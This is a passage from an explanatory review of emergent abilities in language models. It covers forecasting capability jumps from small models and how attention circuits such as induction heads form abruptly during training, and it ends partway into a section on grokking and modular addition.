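An average can also stay flat while scores on different questions move in opposite directions. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU and sorted the questions into ten groups by difficulty. They scored each answer by $-(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the model's probability on the correct option divided by its total probability on all the available options. As training compute grew, scores on the hardest questions fell and then rose in a U shape, while scores on the easiest questions rose, fell and rose again.

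Here is a made-up case with equal numbers of easy and hard questions, showing the average probability on the correct option for five models of increasing compute:

| Questions | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Hard | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| All | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The overall score is flat for four models because the two trends cancel. It rises sharply when scores on the easy questions turn upward for the second time, since both groups are then improving. Wu and Lo found versions of this pattern on six datasets. Under their continuous metric, the overall score on Persian-QA, a BIG-Bench task, became smooth, but scores on MMLU and arithmetic still rose sharply.

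To explain why a larger model would do worse on hard questions, Wu and Lo borrow an earlier proposal that some questions contain an easier, misleading task that models learn first. Their example is an MMLU question that asks where heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The correct option is "cold to hot without external energy". Models trained with fewer than about $3 \cdot 10^{22}$ operations gave it 18 percent on average, the lowest of the four options. They gave 29 percent to "hot to cold without external energy", which Wu and Lo read as the answer to the question without "doesn't". That seems plausible, but the models also gave 29 percent to "cold to hot ever", which overlooking the negation wouldn't explain.

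For the easy questions, Wu and Lo point to double descent, a pattern in which networks get worse as they grow, because they fit noise in their training data, and then get better again. It's unclear how well this applies to language models, which mostly see each document once. Du and colleagues describe their models as underfitting the training text overall.

Wu and Lo's definition of difficulty is also a problem. They count a question as hard if the models below the threshold did badly on it. In their table, the example from the easiest group asks roughly how many Americans favored the Social Security Act in 1935, which most people wouldn't call easy. The smallest models may spread their probability fairly evenly over the options, while somewhat larger ones develop shared preferences that have little to do with the truth. Sorting questions by those preferences would make performance on the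 groups diverge below the threshold. Performance could converge again above it, because those models played no part in the sorting. Part of the pattern could therefore come from the sorting itself. A measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the models, such as how students do on the same questions, would help settle this.

However, scores sometimes really do decline before a jump. Wei mentions published curves on which scores fall over several model sizes and then rise sharply, and doubts that any change of metric would make these curves look smooth. Even if Wu and Lo are right about the cancellation, something must reverse the decline on the hard questions. That could be a new circuit for handling negation or a slow accumulation of facts about heat.

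### Forecasting from tiny success rates

The second prediction matters more in practice, because labs want to know what a model can do before paying to train it. Forecasters can't extrapolate from a score that is stuck at zero or at chance, so they need some other quantity that already changes in small models.

Hu and colleagues forecast the success rate of a model with 2.4 billion parameters by fitting curves to the success rates of models with 30 million to 1.5 billion. They measured these rates with PassUntil, their repeated-sampling method, which can detect rare successes. They made one forecast with a single curve for a whole test and another with a separate curve for each question.

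| Test | Actual success rate | Forecast, one curve | Forecast, curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first model series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

Fitting a separate curve to each question helps because questions improve at different speeds, and a single curve combines nearly solved questions with nearly hopeless ones. For questions with too few successes to fit, Hu and colleagues used the loss on a reference answer instead. On HumanEval, where the model writes short programs, they found that $-\ln(\text{success rate})$ was about 0.22 times that loss. The factor would be 1 if only the reference program counted as correct, but it is lower because many different programs pass the tests. A total loss of 50 on the reference program would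 thus mean about one success in 60,000 attempts, even though the model would almost never reproduce that exact program.

The relative error of 0.05 percent that Hu and colleagues highlight is for the first row. Their error on Emoji Movie is 19 percent, and the single curve did better there. The forecasts also don't extend far, since the 2.4-billion-parameter model used only about 2.6 times the training compute of the largest model behind the curves. That model still failed at least 94 percent of the time on every test, so the forecasts covered progress along the flat part of an exact-match curve. This is useful and supports the scoring explanation for these tasks, but it doesn't show that a jump occurred when predicted.

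Hu and colleagues also used eight BIG-Bench tasks in which the model must pick up an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. On three of them, the smallest models never succeeded, even in 100,000 attempts. On the other five, progress sped up more than a fixed power law allows. A chain of steps can't cause this speedup, because it makes progress slow down. Hu and colleagues suggest instead that a model contains several circuits for the same task and succeeds if any one of them does.

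To see how this speeds progress up, take two hypothetical circuits whose success rates are $e^{-6N^{-0.1}}$ and $e^{-20/N}$, with $N$ in billions of parameters:

| Parameters | Slowly improving circuit | Quickly improving circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.25% | almost 0 |
| 3 billion | 0.46% | 0.13% |
| 10 billion | 0.85% | 14% |
| 30 billion | 1.4% | 51% |

A curve fitted to the first two sizes would mostly reflect the slow circuit and predict a score below 1 percent at 10 billion parameters, but the model would score 14 percent. Each circuit improves smoothly, but the score rises faster once the second overtakes the first. Hu and colleagues see a safety risk here, because forecasters could not predict the stronger circuit from the early trend.

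If the slow circuit were a set of heuristics and the quick one a general algorithm, the speed-up would be a sign of consolidation, but two heuristics that improve at different rates would give the same curve. Hu and colleagues tested their idea only loosely. Their two-circuit formula fit the scores better than a single power law, which is expected because it has twice as many adjustable numbers. Each task had only 20 questions, and they did not look for the circuits inside the networks.

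### Forecasting a threshold by finetuning

PassUntil doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, but Snell and colleagues found a method that does. They finetuned small models, training them further on examples of the task. Finetuned models began to score above chance at a higher pretraining loss (that is, when they were weaker) than models that saw only a few examples in the prompt. With more finetuning examples, even weaker models could do the task.

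The forecast runs this relation backwards. Snell and colleagues took saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter model from the open OpenLLaMA family, finetuned them on different amounts of data and described the scores with a bent line:

$$\text{score} = B + A\,\max(E - L,\ 0)$$

Here $L$ is the pretraining loss, $B$ is the score at chance, $A$ is the slope after the bend and $E$ is the loss at which the bend occurs. They let the bend depend on the number of finetuning examples $D$:

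$$E(D) = k\,(\ln D)^{\alpha} + C$$

After fitting the constants $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$, they set $D$ to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt. The formula then gives the loss at which a model should start to score above chance without finetuning. Without finetuning, the 3-billion-parameter copies all scored at or very near chance, so testing the prediction required larger models.

Snell and colleagues compared the forecasts with results from models of 7 and 13 billion parameters on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical. All four forecasts fell well within 0.1 nats of the true threshold (a nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). Even so, an error of 0.1 nats can correspond to a large difference in model size. Snell and colleagues estimate that a model in Meta's LLaMA 2 family would need about 325 billion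 parameters to get 0.15 nats below the loss of the 70-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a forecast that is off by 0.1 nats could miss the size by a factor of nearly three.

They then left out the later 3-billion-parameter copies to see how early a forecast could succeed. On MMLU, it succeeded with models trained on 4.3 times less compute than the first model to score above chance. The factor was 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA. By comparison, OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's scores from models trained on about a thousandth of its compute, but the smaller models had already begun to succeed on those tasks.

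Snell and colleagues also tried the harder APPS programming benchmark, on which the LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters solved 0.04, 0.04 and 0.16 percent of problems. They forecast that the family would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion, but had no larger LLaMA 2 model to test this on.

They say they don't know why finetuning moves the threshold. It might speed up a change inside the network that more pretraining would have caused anyway, or it might expose an ability that was already there. On MMLU, a few hundred examples may only teach the model to answer with letters. If so, the forecast can help predict when a larger model will pick up the format from the prompt alone, but it is little help in predicting when the model will know the material.

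Wu and Lo forecast jumps without finetuning. Using only models below the threshold, they fit one curve to the easy questions and another to the hard ones, average the two, and use a further fit to convert the result into accuracy. On MMLU, arithmetic and Persian-QA, this predicted the rise better than the usual S-shaped curve. But they chose a quadratic for the hard questions and a fifth-degree polynomial for the easy ones after seeing the shapes they wanted to capture. They also picked each threshold by eye from a graph that included the larger models. Someone forecasting an unfamiliar task would have neither the shapes nor the larger models' results to work from.

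### Probability on the wrong options

Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast even for models that are well above chance. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues traced this difficulty through each step of the score's calculation, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. The calculation starts with the probability that the model assigns to the correct option among everything it could have written. It then divides this by the total probability of the listed options and checks whether the correct option has the largest share.

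For each question, the team measured the correlation between the model's score and training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90 percent of questions when the score was the log probability of the correct option. Dividing the correct option's probability by the total for all the options reduced that share to 40 percent, and switching to accuracy reduced it further. The Brier score did not restore the lost correlation, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

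Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.02 and three wrong ones 0.01 each. The correct option has 40 percent of the total, the largest share, so the model answers correctly. A larger model gives the correct option 0.06 and the wrong ones 0.10, 0.02 and 0.02. The probability of the correct option has tripled, but its share has fallen to 30 percent and the answer is now wrong. Even a perfect forecast of the correct option's probability would not have predicted this error. Such shifts also don't cancel out over many questions, because moving probability between two unlikely options leaves the answer the same, while moving it onto a likely wrong option can change it.

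This limits the scoring explanation, as its original defenders, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, now recognize as coauthors of the paper. The probability of the correct option may well rise smoothly, but the test score also depends on the wrong options, whose probabilities vary by orders of magnitude even when the correct option's probability is the same. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting each wrong option on each question separately. They found that right and wrong options tend to become more probable together, which could help such a forecast, but left open whether it would be accurate enough.

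### How reliable forecasts are now

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to an earlier study that had trained models on several collections of text and tested them on 46 tasks. They asked how often the score followed a simple curve of the form

$$y = a\,e^{cx} + b$$

where $x$ measures how well the model predicts a separate sample of text. It did so on 18 tasks, or 39 percent. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, changed direction, were very noisy, showed no trend or broke through suddenly. Only the last of these resembles an emergent ability, so the 61 percent is no estimate of how often abilities appear suddenly.

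Small changes in the setup also altered the curves. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in one study but followed a clean curve in another that used a different number of answer options. In one of these studies, scores on BoolQ, a test with yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. The text used to measure loss also mattered. On CoQA, a test of questions in conversation, models trained on the RedPajama dataset seemed to improve sooner than models trained on the C4 dataset when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on web text, but the order reversed when they measured it on computer code.

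For the same reason, Du and colleagues' loss threshold of 2.2 isn't universal. They note that loss values depend on the training text and how it is tokenized. Snell and colleagues found that the threshold differed between two versions of OpenLLaMA that differed only in their training data. When loss was measured on the same sample for both, the second version began to beat chance on MMLU at a higher loss.

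The link between loss and ability looks stronger among models trained on the same data. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that such models have the same capabilities when they have the same loss, even if they differ in size, architecture, training settings and tokenizer. They add that those capabilities can still be hard to predict. In their summary of the field, forecasts of test scores have had mixed success, and better metrics remove only some of the irregularity.

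In their own experiments, small models were also very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. When they tried 4 settings at each model size, they saw no scaling law for loss. With 16 they could not estimate one reliably, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. They expect forecasts of test scores to have the same problem, so a bumpy curve through a few small models may just mean that the models were poorly tuned.

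The best recent forecasting results come from a neural network described in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026). The network was trained on publicly available models and predicts a model's later accuracy from that model's past accuracies and its losses on individual tokens. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99 percent, compared with 3.56 percent for S-shaped curves fitted to the loss, and it also worked on model families that were not in its training data. The improvement is consistent with the criticism that averaging the loss discards information. But the average error could be low even if the network missed the few sudden rises in accuracy, which are the cases in dispute.

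### Regularity without a mechanism

A successful forecast shows that scores follow a regular pattern over the tested range, but not that the network changed gradually. Water freezes abruptly at a known temperature, and a circuit could likewise form abruptly at a predictable loss. Snell and colleagues' MMLU result may be an example, because they could forecast the bend even though it remained under a continuous metric. The neural forecaster has lower errors than the fitted curves, yet it doesn't explain what happens inside the models it predicts.

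Failed forecasts are just as hard to interpret, because a forecast could fail due to a new circuit, a shift of probability between two wrong options, or a badly chosen learning rate.

Whether an ability counts as "emergent" depends partly on whether it can be forecast, because the usual definition includes unpredictability. The rise in larger models' MMLU scores would have surprised someone who had only the prompted scores of Snell and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter models, but someone who finetuned those smaller models could have predicted it. By that definition, the same ability in the same larger networks was emergent for the first person and not for the second.

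## How attention circuits form abruptly during training

Researchers compare copies of a network saved during training to see what changes inside it when an ability appears. They have done this most thoroughly for attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens.

### How an induction head works

A transformer stores a vector, or list of numbers, for each token in the text. At first the vector represents little more than the token itself, and each layer then adds information to it. An attention layer contains several attention heads. At position $i$, a head compares a query vector $q_i$ with a key vector $k_j$ from every position $j$ up to and including $i$. It turns the matches into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average the value vectors $v_j$:

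$$w_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{q_i \cdot k_m}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\, v_j$$

(Real models also scale the products $q \cdot k$ by a constant.) The weights make up the head's attention pattern. Queries and keys determine where a head gets its information, and values determine what it copies from there (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*).

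An induction head continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Take the sequence A B C A, where the next token should be B:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head puts most of its weight on the position just before the current one and copies that token's identity forward. The vector at B now also records "preceded by A", and the vector at C records "preceded by B".
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second A produces a query that matches the key "preceded by A". Only B has that key, so B gets most of the weight.
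3. The induction head copies B's identity to the current position, which makes B more probable as the next token.

The circuit normally needs two layers because matching the second A directly with the first wouldn't retrieve B. Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the first A's vector can't record that B came next.

Neither head reduces the loss much without the other. The "preceded by" labels don't affect the prediction until a later head uses them, and the later head can't find the right position until the labels exist. Training adjusts each parameter according to how much a small change would reduce the loss, so at first both heads improve slowly. As one head gets better, improving the other reduces the loss more, so both improve faster.

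### A narrow window in training

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters through training. They measured how much earlier text helps a model predict later text, which they call in-context learning, by taking the loss on the 50th token of a text and subtracting the loss on the 500th.

In models with more than one layer, this difference was under 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion training tokens. By 5 billion it had reached roughly 0.4 nats, and stayed there for the rest of training. A difference of 0.4 nats means the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th. For the large models, the whole change happened in the first 1 or 2 percent of training.

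Induction heads formed in the same window. To detect them, Olsson and colleagues gave the models a sequence of random tokens, repeated it, and checked whether a head attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time. The loss curve also had a small bump in this window, the only stretch of training where the loss fell more steeply than just before. Average loss covers so many different predictions that learning arithmetic, for example, would barely change it, so a visible bump suggests a widespread change.

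Individual predictions changed as one would expect from the circuit. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got much better at completing the name "Dursley" when it had already appeared. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

All-or-nothing scoring can't have produced this jump, since the measure is a difference between two losses. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) compared several measures in one network. The induction heads' attention weights, their direct effect on the output and the average rank of the correct token all changed abruptly at about the same time. Accuracy, which is scored all-or-nothing, rose slightly later because a prediction counts as correct only when the correct token is the most probable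 one.

This jump happens during training, and a plot of the finished models by size would show only a difference between one layer and two. The in-context learning score ended up at about 0.4 nats in both a small two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter one. Only the ordinary one-layer models, which can't form the circuit, stayed low.

The jump is also predictable. Aoyama and colleagues found that the number of training tokens before induction heads form is close to

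$$N = e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}$$

where $B$ is the number of sequences in each training update and $C$ is the number of tokens in each sequence. With sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 46 million tokens for a batch of 16 and 407 million for a batch of 512. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986 for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Model size isn't in the formula because it made no significant difference. So a new circuit can form abruptly at a point that researchers can calculate before training starts.

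### Evidence that induction heads cause the change

Induction heads and in-context learning might appear together because of a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. They let each head blend each token's key with the previous token's key, so that a key could carry information about the preceding token without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning and deeper models acquired it sooner, as expected if induction heads drive it.

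They also removed heads from trained models one at a time. In small models with only attention layers, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from the induction heads. Results from ordinary transformers are harder to interpret because these models also have MLP layers, which process each position separately. In-context learning could come from interactions between the two kinds of layer, and removing a head would disrupt those too.

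The evidence is weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues didn't remove heads from their largest models, and they had only about 15 copies of each, saved at intervals that mostly doubled. With so few copies, two changes can easily seem simultaneous. Olsson and colleagues also suggest that the window may be when a network first learns to combine heads from different layers. That would make other circuits possible besides induction heads, and some of them might account for part of the gain.

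Later work extends the observation to newer models but doesn't settle this question. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) looked for induction heads in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, three open models that use about a billion parameters for each token. Strong induction heads appeared within roughly the first 2 percent of training in all three, although other heads later replaced many of them. Xu examined at most ten saved copies of each model, and the earliest copy of OLMoE came after 20 billion tokens, too late to show how abruptly its induction heads formed.

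### Smooth parts behind an abrupt whole

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, directly tested whether the jump comes from parts that depend on each other. They trained small two-layer, attention-only networks on sequences of handwritten characters and labels. A sequence might contain character X, label 3, character Y, label 5 and then X again, and the network had to answer 3. Each character's label changed at random between sequences, so memorizing the labels didn't help.

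The networks soon learned to choose between the two labels in the sequence, which gave 50 percent accuracy, compared with 20 percent for guessing among all five labels. Accuracy then plateaued for a long time before rising suddenly to 99.99 percent as induction heads formed.

Singh and colleagues then repeated the training with parts of the circuit fixed at their ideal behavior from the start, so the network had to learn only the rest. They used a single induction head to keep the circuit simple.

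| Fixed from the start | How the loss changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 training steps |
| The previous-token head's attention pattern | Much the same |
| Everything the first layer does for the circuit | A sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 steps |
| The first layer and the matching of A with "preceded by A" | Smooth decline with no plateau |
| The copying of the label to the output | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
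| The first layer and the copying | Nearly smooth decline |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the circuit has three main parts: marking each token with its predecessor, matching, and copying. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that copying was easy to learn. Using more characters slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while using more labels slowed copying but not matching. Either change delayed the jump, so its timing depends on whichever part is hardest to learn from the data.

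A simple model shows how smooth parts can produce a sudden gain. Singh and colleagues use vectors, but single numbers are enough. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the strengths of the three parts, and let the loss be $\frac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2$, which is zero when all three are 1. If training follows the slope of the loss, then

$$\frac{da}{dt} = bc\,(1 - abc)$$

and likewise for $b$ and $c$. When $b$ and $c$ are both 0.1, $a$ grows at roughly a hundredth of the speed it would have if both were 1. Starting with all three at 0.1, or with only $a$ at 0.1 and the others fixed at 1, the product $abc$ develops like this:

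| Time | Training all three | Training only $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 0.015 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

Exact-match scoring involves similar arithmetic, since accuracy is a product of token probabilities. A different metric can remove that jump because the product exists only in the score. When an attention circuit forms, the product affects the learning itself. Each part of the circuit improves slowly until the others are strong, so the jump appears in the loss.

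Two other results fit this account, suggesting that the circuit builds up steadily and doesn't need a special batch of data to set it off. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) uses 19 numbers to describe a small network and tracks them through training. Three of them grew large, and those three made up an induction head. Their growth drove the drop in loss, and removing the others didn't slow that drop. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) looked for the training texts that contributed most to induction heads and found them spread evenly over training rather than concentrated around the jump. The heads kept developing even when the researchers withheld 95 percent of the samples in the critical window.

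### Attention to grammar in BERT

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, found a similar sequence of events for grammar in BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words instead of predicting the next one. The pattern may therefore not be limited to induction heads, which perform the simple task of copying. Some of BERT's heads specialize in grammatical relations, such as one that links a noun to its adjective or one that links a verb to its object.

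Chen and colleagues trained BERT with three seeds and measured how often the best attention head for each relation put the most weight on the right word. In every run, this score rose abruptly at about the same point, as the loss began a steep drop that lasted from roughly step 20,000 to step 30,000. Soon after the score leveled off, the models began to improve on BLiMP, a grammar test that pairs a correct sentence with an incorrect one and checks which the model assigns a higher probability. The changes were still sudden when measured with continuous metrics.

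Chen and colleagues tested whether the grammatical ability depends on these heads by adding a penalty to the training loss for attention between grammatically related words. This is a stronger test than removing heads from a finished model. A finished model may fail without them only because the rest of the network has adapted to them, but a network trained with the penalty could develop the ability in some other way.

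| Training | Loss after 100,000 steps | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 74% |
| Penalty throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalty for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |
| Reward throughout | 2.39 | 74% |

When the penalty stayed in place throughout training, the models' grammar never suddenly improved. Chen and colleagues conclude that syntax-tracking attention is necessary for handling complex grammar. The BLiMP scores support a weaker claim, because guessing would score 50 percent and the penalized models still had about 70 percent of the ordinary models' advantage over guessing. The penalty may also have blocked attention that was useful for other reasons, since the models got worse at filling in words generally.

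The short early penalty helped slightly, though the advantage faded with longer training. Chen and colleagues think syntax-tracking attention competes with another strategy, which the network learns at around step 6,000 when the penalty is on. When they removed the penalty well before then, the heads formed sooner and more strongly than usual, but when they kept it on much longer, the jump never happened, even after they removed it. So whether a circuit forms can depend on what else the network has already learned.

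### Bringing an ability out early

The most direct evidence that attention patterns hold abilities back comes from Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They used Pythia, a family of open models with many saved copies from training, in five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size has ten versions that differ in their seeds. They tested four abilities, each with a single prompt:

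- copying: finish the second occurrence of a string of numbers;
- repetition: complete a word split into "atten" and "tion" that has already appeared in the text;
- pattern completion: supply the next entry in a numbered list;
- indirect object identification: after a sentence that mentions Mary and John and has John giving something, name Mary as the recipient.

The researchers counted an ability as present once the correct token was the model's most probable next token, and searched each training run for the first saved copy of the model that met this standard. Larger models met it earlier on average. All ten versions with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned the copying task, but some smaller ones never did, depending on the random seed. If training stops at a fixed point, an ability that larger models learn earlier can look like one that depends on size.

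Checking whether the correct token is the most probable one gives only a yes or no, so Baherwani and colleagues also tracked that token's probability. It stayed very low until the ability appeared, when it rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. The attention patterns changed at the same time. On the copying prompt, two heads that had spread their weight almost evenly took on the patterns of a previous-token head and a copying head. On the Mary and John prompt, one head shifted from putting much of its weight on John to putting most of it on Mary.

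To test whether the new patterns caused the improvement, they used patching, which means copying internal values from one run of a model into another. They took the last saved copy that failed on a prompt and the first that succeeded. In the failing copy, they replaced one head's attention pattern with the pattern from the successful copy. Everything else stayed as it was, including the value vectors:

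$$\text{output} = W_{\text{later}}\, V_{\text{earlier}}$$

Here $W$ is the table of attention weights and $V$ holds the value vectors. They did this for every head except attention sinks, the heads in which later tokens were all shifting their attention to the first token. They ranked the heads by how much the probability of the correct token rose, then patched up to 16 of the top heads together. This recovered most of the jump, and patching more heads generally recovered more of it.

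The failing copy could therefore already do most of what it needed to do once the information arrived from the right place, but it couldn't find that place. This fits Singh and colleagues' account of a circuit whose parts develop together, with the pattern forming last.

The result is less surprising for copying than for the other tasks, though. If a head already copies whatever it attends to, supplying an attention pattern that points at the correct number nearly supplies the answer. Baherwani and colleagues also chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt they used to measure the combined effect, which makes a large effect more likely.

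### Supplying the right pattern from the start

Nobody knows the ideal attention pattern for ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues also trained transformers on artificial tasks for which the ideal pattern is known. In the first task, the model sees 16 random bits and must produce 16 new ones. Each new bit depends on three of the input bits, whose positions stay the same throughout training. The new bit is 1 if an odd number of those three are 1, and 0 otherwise.

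A model must attend to all the relevant bits to do better than chance on this task. Suppose there are three relevant bits and the model has found only the first two, which are 1 and 0. If the third bit is 0, the answer is 1, and if it is 1, the answer is 0, so the model can only guess.

The loss stayed level for long stretches and then fell in sudden steps. Baherwani and colleagues separated the loss by output bit and found that each step came from the model solving one bit. In one case they examined closely, two attention heads converged on the three correct positions just as the loss on that bit fell.

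They then trained new models with an extra term that raised the attention weights on the correct positions. The models still had to learn what to do with the bits, but the plateaus disappeared. In a harder version of the task, where each new bit depends on eight old ones, an ordinary model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while a model trained with the extra term finished learning in fewer than 1,000.

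The number of patterns to search through probably explains part of the difficulty. There are 560 ways to choose three positions out of 16 and 12,870 ways to choose eight, and patterns of medium density were the hardest. But that can't be the whole explanation. There are only 496 ways to choose two positions out of 32, but models with 32 input bits usually failed unless each output depended on just one bit or on all of them.

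The second task uses cellular automata, rows of colored cells in which each cell's next color depends on its current color and those of its two neighbors. The relevant cells always form the same small window, but that window gets harder to find as the rows get longer. With 512 cells per row, models made no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers raised the attention weights on the right window, the plateau lasted about 100 steps, whatever the row length.

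Results on these tasks may also help explain why larger models acquire abilities sooner. Adding attention heads consistently improved learning, and on the bit task even one-dimensional heads worked if there were 128 of them. Baherwani and colleagues suspect that each head searches for a pattern separately, so having more heads makes it more likely that one finds it. Adding layers didn't have the same effect, and on the bit task models with 8 or 12 layers failed while a one-layer model succeeded.

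Some of the delay comes from the transformer's design. MLP-Mixer, a network that learns fixed connections between positions instead of using attention, learned the bit task about ten times faster than a transformer. It did worse on the cellular automata, probably because it has to learn the same window separately at every position.

### How far the Pythia results reach

Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge that their language models all have fewer than a billion parameters and that the four abilities they studied are elementary. Nobody has used this method to show that a missing attention pattern holds back something like multi-step reasoning in a much larger model. The artificial tasks also depend on fixed positions, whereas an induction head has to use the content of the text to find the position it attends to. Content-based patterns may be easier or harder to learn than fixed ones.

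The gaps between saved copies make it hard to say how abrupt the jumps are. After step 512, Pythia's copies are about 1,000 steps apart, or roughly 2 billion training tokens. If a circuit grew gradually between two copies, a probability that rose steadily over 900 steps could look like an instant jump. That rise would still be brief compared with the full run of 143,000 steps.

Probability can also hide early progress, even though it is a continuous metric. If the probability of the correct token rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the change is barely visible on a linear scale, but the loss on that token falls from 9.2 to 4.6. A flat probability curve is therefore weak evidence that nothing was improving. However, this effect doesn't explain the changes in the attention patterns or the effect of patching.

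Relying on single prompts also limits the findings. Baherwani and colleagues used them because different prompts for the same task became solvable at different training steps. Averaging over many prompts would have made the jump more gradual.

### How general each circuit is

An induction head follows the rule that if B followed A before, B is likely to follow A again. The rule applies whatever A and B are, so the head can continue repeated sequences of random tokens that never occurred together in training. Singh and colleagues' networks likewise handled characters they had never seen and pairs of labels that had never appeared together in training. Induction is therefore a very small but general algorithm for copying. It is only a rule of thumb for predicting ordinary text, as the mistake about Mrs Potter shows.

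Some induction heads also match text that is similar but not identical. Olsson and colleagues found heads in their 13-billion-parameter model that copied random sequences and also linked words to their translations. Another head recognized patterns in lines such as "blue pear: 3", where the number depended on whether the first word was a color or a month and whether the second was a fruit or an animal. At the colon, the head put about 65 percent of its attention on earlier lines of the same type. These are selected examples, so they show that heads can do this but not how common it is.

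A syntax head in BERT handles one grammatical relation across many different words. For example, a head that links verbs to their objects works for many verbs, but the network needs other heads for the other relations in a sentence.

It is less clear how widely Pythia's copying circuit applies. Baherwani and colleagues compared the 16 most important attention heads for different copying prompts in seven versions of the 410-million-parameter model. On average, 23 percent of the heads that mattered for either of two prompts mattered for both, compared with about 5 percent for heads chosen at random. In individual versions, the overlap ranged from 7 to 46 percent. The prompts therefore share some heads, but a single copying circuit that worked on every prompt would have made them all solvable at the same training step. Baherwani and colleagues suspect that other circuits determine when copying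 applies and that the model learns these at different times. If so, a model could have a general method for copying long before it used it everywhere it would help.

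## Grokking: gradual construction behind a sudden result

In grokking, a network learns its training examples almost perfectly but fails on examples it hasn't seen, then starts to get the unseen ones right much later in the same training run. Researchers have examined the internal workings of some of these networks, which are probably the clearest case of a general algorithm replacing memorized answers.

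In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found the effect in small transformers trained on tables of arithmetic. Their best-known example is division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 96, as the hours on a clock start again after 12. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 6 comes after 5. The network trained on half of the table and was close to perfect on that half within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it improved very little until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up.

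Training loss drops when induction heads form, but in grokking it is already low when performance on unseen examples jumps, so a developer who watched only training loss would miss the jump. All-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain the delay, because the loss on unseen examples is a continuous metric and it got worse from about step 100 to step 100,000 before beginning its final fall.

The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. On a task about combining reorderings of five objects, Power and colleagues gave the network between 25 and 30 percent of the table. Each percentage point they removed added 40 to 50 percent to the median time before the network generalized. At that rate, removing five points makes the wait five to eight times longer. With larger training sets, the scores on seen and unseen examples rose closer together. On a few operations, such as $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo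 97, networks memorized their training examples but did not generalize within the allotted steps, even with 95 percent of the table.

### Adding on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add pairs of numbers modulo 113, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. They found that the trained network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by rotation.

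Addition modulo 7 is small enough to follow by hand. The sum 5 + 4 is 9, which wraps around to 2. With the seven numbers spaced evenly around the circle, adding 1 is a turn of about 51.4 degrees.

1. The network represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle. For 5 these are −0.22 and −0.97, and for 4 they are −0.90 and −0.43.
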